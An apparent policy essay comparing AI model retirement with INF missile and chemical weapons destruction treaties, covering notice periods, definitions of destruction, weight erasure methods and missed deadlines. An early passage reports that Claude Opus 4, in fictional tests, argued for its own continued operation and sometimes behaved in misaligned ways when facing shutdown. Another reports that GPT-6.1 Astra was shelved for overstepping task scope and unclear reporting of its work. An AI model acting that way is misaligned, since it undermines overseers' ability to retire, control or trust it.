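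Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic usually shuts retired models down completely, but it made an exception for Opus 3 because the model was popular, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports. It has promised nothing similar for later models.

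Part of the company's reasoning would also count against rollback. Besides the loss to users and researchers, the company raises what it calls its most speculative concern, that models may have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Anyone who takes that concern seriously will object much more strongly to erasing a model than to storing it.

The company's other concern, about safety, has no counterpart in the missile case. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued operation when told of a plan to take it offline, and when the scenario left no other option, it sometimes engaged in what the company calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". These artificial tests don't show that a model would interfere with a real retirement. But some companies now let models write and run code on company systems, so it would be a simple precaution to keep a model due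 for withdrawal away from the software that withdraws it.

### A model that a government switched off

In June 2026 the US government forced a widely available model out of service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it disabled both models for everyone.

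According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and did not specify the government's concern. Both models were off by the next day, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

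Most of what is publicly known about the cause of the order comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past the model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that it repeated the test with weaker models, which found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. If so, the order removed an ability that other models on the market already had, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

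The official explanation is less detailed. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties had asked what evidence the department relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what would have to happen for the restriction to end (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

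The controls lasted 18 days. During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

The episode is encouraging about how quickly a model can be withdrawn. A government took a leading model away from the public within about a day, without sending anyone to a data centre. It could do so because a single company controlled the model and obeyed the order. The order stopped people from using Fable 5 but left the weights alone, so the model could return quickly.

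OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which cites The New York Times. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the scope of its task and on telling users clearly what work it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The NDTV Profit article mentions no deletion of the model. A developer that shelves a model for its behaviour has good reason to keep the file, since it may be able to correct the fault with more training.

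The shelved model, Astra, would be harder for an inspector to check than the suspended one, Fable 5. Anyone with an account could confirm that Fable 5 had stopped responding, but Astra had no public users, so nobody outside OpenAI would notice if its staff kept using it. A treaty that required only withdrawal from the market would let a developer keep running its most capable models in-house, where they could help most in building new ones.

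### How long Model M's customers would need

Past retirements give a rough range of times for Model M. One major developer considers sixty days the minimum acceptable notice, and the longest it has given is about six months. But the company chose these periods, and customers may have taken more or less time to move. The figures also come from cases in which customers moved to a newer, usually better model.

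M's customers would instead be moving to a weaker model if the rival state's equivalent is also retired, since the best remaining closed models will be less capable than M. A customer who uses M to summarise documents could probably switch in an afternoon and spend a few weeks testing the results. A customer whose product depends on something that only M does well might have to redesign it or drop it. The six fine-tuned versions and 30 adapters would be useless with any other model, so their owners would have to train replacements. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the time M's customers would need, with perhaps a few exceptions for hospitals and similar users. Two months would be enough only for customers with simple uses.

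The company could spread those six months over its ten data centres, as the INF Treaty spread withdrawal over missile units:

- On day 0 the company announces the retirement and stops accepting new customers.
- On day 60 it stops running M in two data centres, and then in two more every 30 days, so that the last two stop on day 180.
- Within 60 days of each closure, inspectors visit the data centre and check that its chips no longer hold M's weights. The last visit takes place by day 240.

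The rival would follow the same calendar, and after each step the two governments could compare how many data centres each had closed. They would learn little about hidden copies from the first closures, but each would see whether the other was willing to lose customers, which is hard to fake.

Negotiators might also want a pause between closing the last data centre and erasing the final files. Each side could keep one encrypted copy of its model under the other's seal, at a site without the chips needed to run it, much as the INF Treaty kept missiles and launchers 1,000 kilometres apart. If one side turned out to be cheating, the other could break the seal and have its model running again within days. But each government would know that the other could do the same, and would be more tempted to extend the pause with every month. If negotiators want a pause, they should set its end date before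 the first data centre closes.

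## Making a weapon or a model unusable

When the pause ends, the owners of Model M and its rival have to destroy what they hold, and by then the two governments need to have agreed on what counts as destroyed. The CWC defined destruction by its result and left most of the method to each state, while the INF Treaty came with a protocol that specified where crews had to cut.

### The legal definition of destruction

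The OPCW's *Declarations* page defines destruction as converting the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and making munitions and other devices permanently unusable as weapons. The word "essentially" matters because a well-funded chemist can make nerve agent from many starting materials, so no waste product could meet an absolute standard.

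The Convention forbids dumping chemical weapons in any body of water, burying them on land or burning them in an open pit. Each state may choose any other method, but must carry it out at designated, properly equipped facilities, using a process that inspectors can verify. *The Destruction of Weapons Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the cruder methods governments had long used. A shell on the seabed or under a field still contains its agent, and fishing crews in the Baltic have hauled up lumps of mustard decades after the dumping. An open fire destroys much of the agent but spreads some of the rest downwind.

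The rules also allow the owner of a weapon awaiting destruction to maintain it, but not to replace its agent or munition bodies or change its original characteristics. Without this limit, a state could have renewed an ageing stockpile and justified the work as a safety measure.

A binary shell holds two less toxic chemicals in separate compartments, and they combine into nerve agent in flight. A state could destroy only one of them, claim progress, and keep the other for later. The Convention therefore requires a state that destroys some of the "key component" to destroy a matching amount of the other chemical, calculated from the ratio in the shell.

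### Incineration and neutralisation

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists three basic technologies for destroying chemical weapons: incineration, low-temperature neutralisation and explosive destruction. In explosive destruction, workers detonate a whole munition inside a sealed steel chamber, which suits shells too corroded or damaged to open safely. Incineration and neutralisation destroyed most of the tonnage.

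At the American incineration plants, remote-controlled machines removed the explosive charge from a shell and drained the liquid agent into a tank. One furnace burned the agent at roughly 1,500 °C, and the exhaust passed through a second chamber at about 1,100 °C to break down anything that survived. Another furnace burned the explosives, and a third heated the empty metal bodies until no agent remained, so that the plant could send them for scrap.

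Mustard contains carbon, hydrogen, chlorine and sulphur, and burns to carbon dioxide, water, hydrogen chloride and sulphur dioxide. Sarin, a nerve agent, contains fluorine and phosphorus instead of chlorine and sulphur, so burning it gives off hydrogen fluoride and phosphorus oxides. The plant sprayed the exhaust with an alkaline solution, which turned the acid gases into salts, and then filtered the remaining gas. This left brine, ash and scrap metal.

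American planners worked to a standard of destroying 99.9999 per cent of the agent in the furnace, which would leave one gram of every tonne. *The Destruction of Weapons Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives 15 milligrams of VX, another nerve agent, as enough to kill an average person, so one gram is more than 60 lethal doses. The plant therefore needed filters and alarms as much as it needed furnaces.

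Neutralisation, the method that the crew of the *Cape Ray* used on Syria's chemicals, works at much lower temperatures. For mustard, the American plant at Pueblo in Colorado washed the agent out of the shell and stirred it into hot water. The water replaced the chlorine atoms and produced thiodiglycol, an industrial chemical, and hydrochloric acid, which caustic soda then turned into ordinary salt. For sarin, a plant mixes the agent with caustic soda solution, which strips off the fluorine atom that makes it so poisonous. The balanced reactions give the quantities for one tonne of agent:

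| | Mustard | Sarin |
|---|---|---|
| Caustic soda needed | 503 kg | 571 kg |
| Main product | 768 kg of thiodiglycol | 1,143 kg of a phosphonate salt |
| Other product | 735 kg of table salt | 300 kg of sodium fluoride |
| Why more treatment follows | A factory can turn thiodiglycol back into mustard | The salt keeps the bond between carbon and phosphorus found in most nerve agents |
| Usual further treatment | Bacteria digest the thiodiglycol, or a furnace burns it | A furnace or very hot, pressurised water breaks the bond |

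In practice the plants used a large excess of water, so a tonne of agent became many tonnes of contaminated liquid, called *hydrolysate*. At Pueblo, tanks of bacteria consumed the thiodiglycol on site. At Newport, Indiana, the Army neutralised its VX and trucked the hydrolysate to a commercial incinerator in Texas, despite objections from people who lived nearby.

Neutralisation appealed to communities that did not want an incinerator nearby. It destroyed the agent within hours, but the liquid waste it produced could sit in tanks for months or years before treatment.

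### Whether Russia's first stage counted

In October 1987, the Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats and experts the whole process of destroying a chemical weapon in a single demonstration at its Shikhany military testing ground. According to the United Nations' *CD/789*, crews opened a 250-kilogram bomb filled with sarin, moved the agent into a reactor, destroyed it with a heated chemical reaction and then used more heat to break down the products.

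Russia's full-size plants neutralised chemical agent and dealt with the resulting "reaction mass" in separate stages. At Maradykovsky, which destroyed aircraft bombs filled with nerve agent, the second stage could come long after the first. Russia had a treaty deadline to meet and wanted the agent to count as destroyed once it was neutralised.

Critics argued that this was not yet destruction. The reaction mass was toxic and still contained chemicals that the Convention lists as precursors, so a state could in principle use it as a starting material. In their view, Russia had converted the agent, but not to "a form unsuitable for production of chemical weapons". Russia's defenders could answer that nobody could fire the liquid, and that anyone who wanted new nerve agent would find it easier to start from fresh chemicals than from the impure reaction mass.

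Russia and the OPCW's staff agreed a verification plan for the Maradykovsky plant and sent it to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, for approval in April 2007 (OPCW 2007). The plan was still awaiting approval in September. A leaked American cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes a "stand-off" in which Russia had responded by holding up documents for the American plants at Pine Bluff and Newport. Newport used the same basic method on VX, so any strict standard that Washington applied to Maradykovsky could also be applied to Newport.

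Russia's chemical weapons counted as destroyed before all the waste had been treated. The last Russian plant, at Kizner, finished on 27 September 2017, and the OPCW marked the complete destruction of the country's declared stock. Green Cross, an environmental group that had followed the programme closely, congratulated Russia on meeting its legal obligation but added that the country still had thousands of tons of toxic waste to treat. Similarly, when the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last American munition in July 2023, it said it would continue to monitor waste disposal at Pueblo and Blue Grass.

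This was a reasonable way to settle it, because destroying the agent ended the danger to other states, and the remaining danger was mostly to people who lived near the tanks. But the argument took up months of diplomacy that a clearer text could have avoided. The definition described the end state but did not specify the point in a two-stage process at which an inspector should record a tonne as destroyed.

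### Sawing, burning and exploding missiles

The INF Treaty left less room for this kind of argument. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out steps for each type of missile, launcher and transporter. The steps were meant to let the other side count the eliminated items reliably and to prevent anyone from restoring them.

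Crews had to blow up or burn solid-fuel missiles such as the Pershing II and the SS-20. They then crushed, flattened, burned or blew up whatever survived, including nozzles and motor cases. Cruise missiles had no large rocket stages to burn, so crews sawed the body in half lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail. For the old liquid-fuelled SS-4 and SS-5, they cut off the engine nozzles and cut the propellant tanks in two.

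| Missile | Owner | Number | Permitted procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | United States | 234 | Explode or burn |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | Explode or burn |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 | Cut |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | Explode, burn or launch |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | Explode or burn |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | Explode or burn |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | 149 | Cut (or launch) |
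| SS-5 | Soviet Union | 6 | Cut (or launch) |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 | Cut |

The Soviet figures come from the official inspection history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Crews blew up, burned or launched 2,014 missiles, and the other 678 were of types that crews normally cut up. American crews fired the Pershing stages while they were fixed to the ground, a technique called static firing, whereas Soviet crews at Kapustin Yar and Saryozek used explosives. Soviet crews also launched 72 SS-20s from sites near Kansk and Chita in the second half of 1988. If they blew up all their other solid-fuel missiles, they destroyed about 1,540 that way.

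The treaty allowed missiles to be destroyed by launching only if they were intermediate-range, and only in the first six months. Crews had to fire one missile at a time, at least six hours apart, into an existing impact area, with every stage igniting. They could not use the missile as a target for testing missile defences, and they could not collect data from the flight apart from unencrypted signals needed for safety. Burning stages could not carry measuring instruments either. Without these rules, each side could have used the launches as dozens of missile tests.

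Model M would pose a similar problem. During the six months customers have to move off M, the company could have it answer millions of questions and use the answers to train a smaller, legal model. Negotiators who followed the INF approach would ban collecting M's outputs in bulk for training as soon as the treaty took effect.

Many of the sawing instructions require the cut to fall "at locations that are not assembly joints". Missiles and launchers consist of sections that bolt together, so a crew that took a launcher apart at the joints could have reassembled it. If the cut goes through solid metal, the owner has to manufacture new parts to rebuild it.

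The protocol's rules were less strict for trucks. Crews had to cut the chassis of a Pershing II launcher in two, but on an SS-20 launcher they removed the launching machinery and its mountings and cut at least 0.78 metres off the back, which left a heavy truck that could still carry ordinary loads. Each side could also put up to 15 missiles on static display in museums and similar places after removing the fuel, and these counted as eliminated. A few of the missiles in the table may have been displayed this way.

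The last SS-20 elimination, at Kapustin Yar in May 1991, also followed the protocol. The crew crushed the front sections of two missiles, along with their instrument compartments and re-entry vehicles (the shells that protect warheads on the way down), and then blew up the missiles themselves.

### The parts that both sides kept

Those front sections no longer contained the warheads. The protocol allowed each owner to remove the nuclear device and the guidance elements before a missile reached the elimination site, and it set no conditions on what the owner then did with them.

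The United States rebuilt the Pershing II's W85 warhead as an aircraft bomb, the B61-10, and stored the W84 warheads from its cruise missiles. Much less is public about the Soviet warheads or about either side's guidance units, whose gyroscopes and electronics either country could have reused or stripped for parts.

The INF Treaty destroyed missiles but left their warheads intact, so critics could fairly say that it had destroyed the cheaper half of the weapon. Inspectors who watched a warhead being dismantled would have learned how the other side built it, and neither government would have accepted that. Plutonium also cannot be burned in the open, so destroying warheads would have required special plants and many more years. The treaty could leave warheads alone because a warhead without a suitable missile was no threat at the ranges the treaty covered, and each side could watch the factories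 the other would need to build new missiles.

A company that deletes an AI model keeps its training data, its code, its records of which settings worked and the engineers who remember the rest. These correspond to the warhead and guidance unit that the INF Treaty let each side remove before destroying a missile. But with a model, unlike a missile, the part destroyed is the expensive one, because producing the weights required a huge training run.

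### What "unusable" could mean for a model

Negotiators could adapt the Convention's wording and define destruction as a process that converts a model's weights, essentially irreversibly, to a form from which nobody can run the model or rebuild it. The difficulty is deciding how much the owner has to do before the definition applies. There are three possible levels:

| Level | What the owner must do | Closest counterpart in the treaties |
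|---|---|---|
| Erase one stored copy | Wipe the files on a particular device | Sawing one cruise missile in half |
| Erase every copy | Wipe everything on the register and anything missing from it | Destroying a whole stockpile, declared or not |
| Remove the ability to make it again | Also give up the data, code, records and chips that could produce a replacement | Destroying or converting the factories |

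Most of the argument about retiring models goes unresolved because people use "delete" for all three. A company's claim that deleting a model takes an afternoon and Barnett's claim that verified deletion is unsolved can both be true, because the company means one copy and Barnett means every copy.

"Every copy" would have to include altered copies. If M's file stores each weight in 16 bits, a standard program can round the weights to 4 bits. This cuts the file from 1 terabyte to about 250 gigabytes and usually reduces the model's ability only a little. The rounded file's hash would not match the register, but the file would still be M for any purpose that matters to a rival.

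Partial destruction works less well on models than on missiles, which are scrap once sawn in half. If a company deleted 10 of a model's 100 layers, the file would be useless, but the company could probably retrain the missing layers with a fraction of the original compute, because the other 90 still hold most of what the model learned. The INF rule about assembly joints has no equivalent for models. The whole file has to be deleted, because there is no place to cut it that would force the owner to start again.

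Researchers call training a model to forget a dangerous skill *unlearning*. Like the treatment of the SS-20's truck, it is meant to remove the dangerous part and let the owner keep the rest. It is less reliable, though, because brief extra training often brings back the skill that the developer thought it had removed. Inspectors would also find it harder to check whether a skill is gone than to measure a shortened chassis.

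### How to erase one copy

Deleting a file normally removes its entry from the computer's index of where files sit on the disk and marks the space as free. The data stay there until something else overwrites them, and recovery software can often find them. An owner who wants to destroy a model's weights can overwrite them, destroy the device that holds them, or encrypt them and destroy the key.

**Overwriting** replaces every number in the file with zeros or random values. On a modern hard drive, a single pass is enough. At 250 megabytes a second, a typical speed for a large drive, overwriting M's 1 terabyte takes a little over an hour, and overwriting a full 20-terabyte drive takes about 22 hours.

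Solid-state drives, which store data in memory chips, are harder to erase by overwriting. Their cells wear out with use, so a controller inside the drive spreads new data across the chips. When a program tries to overwrite a file with zeros, the controller may write them elsewhere and leave the old values in cells the program cannot reach. Manufacturers therefore build in a command that erases all the cells, including the spare ones, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

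**Destroying the device** avoids that question. A degausser, which is a strong magnet, wipes a hard drive but not a solid-state drive. A shredder works on both, but the pieces must be small because a fragment of a memory chip can hold readable data. American security rules call for particles of about 2 millimetres when a solid-state drive holds secret material. Inspectors would probably find shredding the most convincing method, since it most resembles the missile destruction their predecessors watched at Kapustin Yar.

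But large data centres usually split a file into blocks and store copies of each block across many drives that also hold other customers' data. The company cannot shred those drives without destroying its customers' files too. Copies of M may also remain in old backups, which some systems keep for months before reusing the space, and drives that failed while holding a block of M may be in a bin or on their way back to the manufacturer.

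**Destroying the key** works even when the weights are scattered across storage. The company encrypts the weights, which scrambles them using a secret number called a key, and then erases the key. Every encrypted block becomes useless at once, including those on old backups and failed drives. A common standard uses a 256-bit key, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer trying 10¹⁸ keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

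This method works only on files that the company encrypted before they spread. If M spent a year unencrypted in ten data centres, encrypting it now only adds another copy, and someone still has to overwrite the originals. The key is also far easier to copy than the weights, since it takes up 32 bytes and an employee could write it down as 64 characters.

A scrambled file with no key is in practice destroyed, unless someone kept the key or mathematicians break the cipher. A cautious rival would treat the file and the key like the two chemicals in a binary shell, which are harmless alone and which the CWC required states to destroy in matching amounts. The owner of M should erase the key first, which takes effect at once, and then overwrite the scrambled files over the following weeks. To avoid a dispute like the one over Maradykovsky, the treaty text should say which of the two steps counts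 as destruction and set a date for the other.

Encryption could also help with the sealed copies that the two governments might keep during a pause. A device could generate the key, encrypt the file and give each government half of the key, so that neither could read the file alone. Either government could then end the pause by erasing its half, which would make the file unreadable. It would not need to trust the other side, as long as no unencrypted copy or complete key existed elsewhere.

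### Why a chemical plant is a poor comparison

Destroying a single copy takes little time or money, even with the slow methods. Overwriting the eleven drives that would hold everything on M's register takes less than a day if the company wipes them at the same time, and it can reuse them the next morning. If the governments insisted on shredding, replacing the drives would cost about $11,000, even at $1,000 each. Copies in the memory of working chips are even easier to destroy, because ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

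Destroying chemical weapons was slow and expensive because mustard and sarin can kill the workers who open the shells, and many shells contain explosives. Treating a tonne of agent in a furnace or reactor produces more than a tonne of brine, salt and contaminated water, which needs disposal. Overwriting a file exposes nobody to hazardous material and leaves no waste. It therefore requires no special plant, emissions permits or distance from towns, and there is no waste disposal for neighbours to object to.

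Sawing up cruise missiles resembles deleting a model more closely than destroying chemical weapons does, since it took ordinary tools and left scrap. But a crew could saw up only so many missiles in a day, while a company can wipe a thousand connected drives as fast as one.

So a government should not get ten years to erase a model's files by citing the record of chemical weapons destruction. That record is more useful for wording a treaty on AI models than for estimating how long erasing them will take.

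Erasing the copies on the register takes little extra work, and the difficulty is with copies that nobody listed. Removing the ability to make M again is harder to define. The company could delete its training data and code, but much of the data comes from the public internet, its engineers would remember how they built M, and other companies use similar methods. The compute cap would be the obstacle to making a second M. M took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so 10,000 chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 58 days to repeat the run, and the company would have to hide a large data centre running at full power the whole time.

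## Setting deadlines, and why they were met or missed

Erasing the files on Model M's register would take about a day, so the two governments could choose almost any date. The negotiators of the earlier treaties had to set dates for much slower work. American and Soviet crews destroyed the last INF missiles three weeks early. Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles under the CWC, and only India and South Korea met a final deadline, each after an extension.

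### The chemical timetable

The CWC's main schedule covered Category 1 weapons, such as those filled with sarin or mustard gas. Its deadlines ran from 29 April 1997, when the Convention took effect, according to the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Years after the Convention took effect | Date | Minimum share of Category 1 weapons destroyed |
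|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2000 | 1% |
| 5 | April 2002 | 20% |
| 7 | April 2004 | 45% |
| 10 | April 2007 | 100% |

A state also had to finish testing its first destruction plant within two years, so the 1 per cent was in effect a trial run. The low early figures gave governments time to build plants and learn to operate them, and meant that no state had to give up most of its arsenal while a rival kept its own. States had to destroy Category 2 and 3 weapons on a shorter schedule, in equal annual amounts over five years.

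A state that fell behind could ask for more time, but extra time for the 20 per cent step did not move the deadline for the 45 per cent step. To extend the last step, a state had to apply by April 2006, and no extension could run past 29 April 2012, 15 years after the Convention took effect. During an extension, the state had to report to the OPCW's Executive Council every 90 days.

The extension clause was largely a concession to Russia. Stephen Ledogar, who represented the United States in the negotiations, testified to the Senate that the Russians had warned of trouble with a ten-year limit, and that the other negotiators kept the limit but added the possibility of five more years (cited in Koplow, *Train Wreck*, 2013).

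### What the eight states did

Most of the figures below come from Koplow and from *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article by a lawyer who took part in the negotiations.

| State | Tonnes declared | First deadline | Extended to | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | No request | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 (estimate) | April 2007 | December 2008 | July 2008 |
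| India | About 2,000 (estimate) | April 2007 | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | About 1,400, mostly Category 2 | April 2007 | April 2012 | Category 1 in January 2014, the rest in November 2017 |
| Iraq | Unknown quantity in two bombed bunkers | No fixed date | – | 2018 |
| Russia | About 40,000 | April 2007 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| Syria | About 1,300 | June 2014 | – | January 2016, apart from weapons found since |
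| United States | About 28,000 | April 2007 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

Iraq and Syria joined the Convention after the ten years had run out, so the ordinary schedule did not apply to them. The estimates for India and South Korea are probably too high, because subtracting the other states' figures from the OPCW's total of 72,304 tonnes leaves only about 1,600 tonnes for the two together. Both governments have been secretive, and South Korea insisted that OPCW documents refer to it only as "a State Party".

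Albania had the smallest stockpile and still missed its deadline by about ten weeks, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. Albania never asked for an extension, and the OPCW took no formal action. Libya had destroyed about half of its mustard agent when a heating unit broke down in February 2011. Civil war followed, and United Nations sanctions blocked the spare parts, so work resumed only in April 2013.

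By the original deadline in April 2007, the possessor states had eliminated only about a quarter of all declared stocks, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011). When the last possible extension ran out in April 2012, Russia had destroyed 24,961 tonnes, or 62 per cent of its stock, and the United States had destroyed 24,924 tonnes, or 90 per cent. The United States had started in 1990 and Russia in December 2002, so Russia destroyed about the same tonnage in less than half the time.

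### Japan's abandoned weapons in China

The Japanese army left large numbers of chemical shells and bombs in China during the Second World War, many of them buried. The CWC obliges Japan to destroy them, and the original deadline was again 2007. The OPCW moved it to 2012, and Japan and China then agreed on plans that ran to 2016, 2022 and now 2027.

The latest plan, in the OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), sets a deadline of the end of 2027 for destroying weapons at the largest burial site, Haerbaling, and weapons in storehouses that Japan had declared by the end of 2022. Work at another site, Liaoyuan, was to start in early 2026 and finish "as early as possible". The plan has no completion date for weapons that search teams find later.

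Abandoned Japanese chemical weapons are still being found in China. By March 2023, more than 140 search and excavation operations outside Haerbaling had found 60,025 weapons, according to Japan's statement to the OPCW (2023). Japan also said that new destruction chambers at Haerbaling, in use since October 2022, had 12 times the capacity of the earlier ones. Japan told a meeting of CWC members in November 2025 that its spending on the project had fallen by 6.8 per cent that year, according to the Gansu provincial government's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*. China's delegate replied that Japan's report avoided the fundamental problems and blamed the delays partly on Japan's "insufficient attention". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson raised the delays again in April 2026, CGTN (2026) reported.

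Japan deserves some of this criticism, but nobody could have met a single deadline for destroying weapons whose location was unknown. The same problem would arise if a copy of Model M turned up on an old backup tape. The treaty could give the owner a fixed time after discovery, perhaps a week, to destroy it, instead of setting a calendar date.

### Why the American programme ran late

In 1985 American officials expected to finish destroying the country's chemical weapons in 1994, nine years later. By 2002 they expected to finish in 2016, and in April 2012 the Defense Department forecast late 2023. The expected finish was then eleven years away, further off than when the programme began.

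Harold Smith, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1994 that the ten-year timetable was technically "well within our grasp", but added that nobody could predict the effects of permits and lawsuits.

The plants were hard to build. Most of the technology was new, and each storage site needed its own plant because Congress had banned moving the munitions between states. After construction, staff spent a long trial phase testing every system before they handled any agent. In 2010 the Defense Department concluded that sending the remaining weapons to existing incinerators was the only option with a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017, but the ban ruled it out.

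The weapons were also in worse condition than the planners had assumed. The liquid in some shells had partly solidified, and the machines could not drain it. Brugger reported that an Army spokesman blamed early delays on stricter environmental rules and the difficulty of draining old weapons, and that a Pentagon review followed, completed in 2001.

Permits made the design problems worse. The General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, found in 2003 that permit problems had delayed several plants. Sometimes engineers had changed the software or the design, and each change needed a new approval. Accidents also caused delays. The largest plant, at Tooele in Utah, stopped work from July 2002 to March 2003 after a maintenance worker came into contact with nerve agent, and it had several shorter shutdowns afterwards.

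Many people living near the depots opposed having an incinerator there. The National Academy of Sciences had judged incineration safe, but Congress sided with the residents in Colorado and Kentucky. In 2000, Congress barred construction of a destruction plant at Lexington, Kentucky, until officials had demonstrated six alternatives.

Comparing the sites shows roughly how much delay this caused. All five incineration sites had finished by January 2012. Pueblo in Colorado and Lexington, which together held about 10 per cent of the stockpile, took until 2023. Lexington's share was 475 tonnes, less than 2 per cent of the total.

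The Army also used neutralisation at Aberdeen in Maryland and finished almost two years ahead of schedule, so the method alone does not explain why Pueblo and Lexington were late. Aberdeen held a single agent in bulk containers, without explosives, whereas Pueblo and Lexington held assembled shells and rockets. These were the most awkward weapons to destroy, and nobody had yet proved the methods on them. Budget cuts in 2006 then slowed both plants further.

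The auditors put much of the blame on management. They reported in 2000 that a complex structure and poor coordination had hindered the programme, and in 2003 that it "remains in turmoil". The Defense Department agreed with the 2003 findings. However, a 2011 departmental review of overruns at the last two plants concluded that the main cause was unrealistic earlier estimates, which would mean that even a well-run programme would have missed the date.

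Better management helped after 2007. The Army applied lessons from the first incinerators and gave contractors financial rewards for performance. According to Nguyen, in *U.S. Unable to Meet CWC 2012 Deadline*, the Pentagon expected in 2006 to destroy only 66 per cent of the stockpile by April 2012, but it destroyed 90 per cent.

Russia fell behind mainly because it was short of money. Its economy had collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up, and the country reached the 1 per cent step in April 2003, three years late. Foreign governments helped pay for the plants, though they argued with Russia over secrecy and over who would be liable for an accident. In 2003 the American auditors thought Russia might need 40 years to destroy its stock, but it took 14.

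Both governments also had a duty that conflicted with the deadline. Article IV of the CWC requires each state to give "the highest priority" to people's safety and the environment when destroying its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *US Chemical Arms Schedule Extended* (2012) reports that Paul Walker, an environmental campaigner who followed the work for years, said in 2012 that preventing injuries mattered more than meeting any deadline. The United States could have used the safety clause as a legal defence for its lateness, but it did not.

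### The 2011 decision

The United States received its five-year extension in December 2006, although it had said in its application that it did not expect to meet the new date. The treaty's other members therefore knew more than five years ahead that it would probably miss the deadline.

The members could have used the CWC's penalty clause, which lets them suspend a state's rights under the Convention and refer a serious case to the United Nations. They could also have amended the deadline. Instead they adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), a decision that applied to Libya, Russia and the United States and set no new deadline. It required the late states to:

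- finish "in the shortest time possible", at their own expense and under inspection
- submit a detailed plan with a completion date of their own
- report and give a closed briefing at every regular session of the Executive Council, and again at the annual conference of all members
- invite a delegation from the Council to visit their plants and meet officials.

The OPCW's Director-General also had to write his own progress reports, based on what the inspectors saw. The decision stated that the delays were unrelated to the three states' commitment to destroy their weapons, and it did not call the lateness a violation.

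Iran objected when explaining its vote, saying that the text should have recognised a case of non-compliance, reported it to the United Nations and set a strict time limit. Iran had its own quarrel with Washington, but Koplow reached a similar legal conclusion. He argued that the United States and Russia were in "material breach" of the treaty even though neither had acted in bad faith, and that Washington should say so publicly.

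Most governments were more forgiving and attributed the overruns to technical and economic problems, according to CBW Events. In 2011 the OPCW's Director-General said that the two large possessors would be late for reasons nobody had anticipated in the negotiations. This was generous to Russia, which had raised the problem during those negotiations.

Of the three states, Russia chose December 2015 and finished 21 months late, Libya chose December 2016 and finished 11 months late, and the United States chose September 2023 and finished about two months early. So the decision kept the duty to destroy every weapon but gave up any fixed date for doing so.

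That was probably the right choice for chemical weapons. A suspension would have antagonised the states that held nearly all the remaining stock, without getting destruction plants built any faster. The drawback was political, because Russia and Iran used the missed deadlines to question the American commitment to the CWC, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization*.

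But other governments could safely be patient only because the remaining weapons were old, locked in guarded bunkers and under inspection. Koplow himself thought they had little military value. Patience with a state still running a banned AI model would be much harder to justify.

### Why the INF deadlines held

The INF Treaty set deadlines of 18 months for shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest. The two sides destroyed their 2,692 missiles at an average of about 75 a month. The official inspection history, on the Federation of American Scientists website, gives the Soviet totals for each treaty year.

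| Treaty year | SS-12 and SS-23 (shorter-range) | SS-20 | SS-4, SS-5 and SSC-X-4 | Total | Share of Soviet missiles destroyed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 600 | 192 | 230 | 1,022 | 55% |
| 1989–90 | 357 | 262 | 5 | 624 | 89% |
| 1990–91 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

The first two rows are not exact. The history's table puts all 149 SS-4s in the first year, but its text dates the last one's destruction to May 1990, so some belong in the second year.

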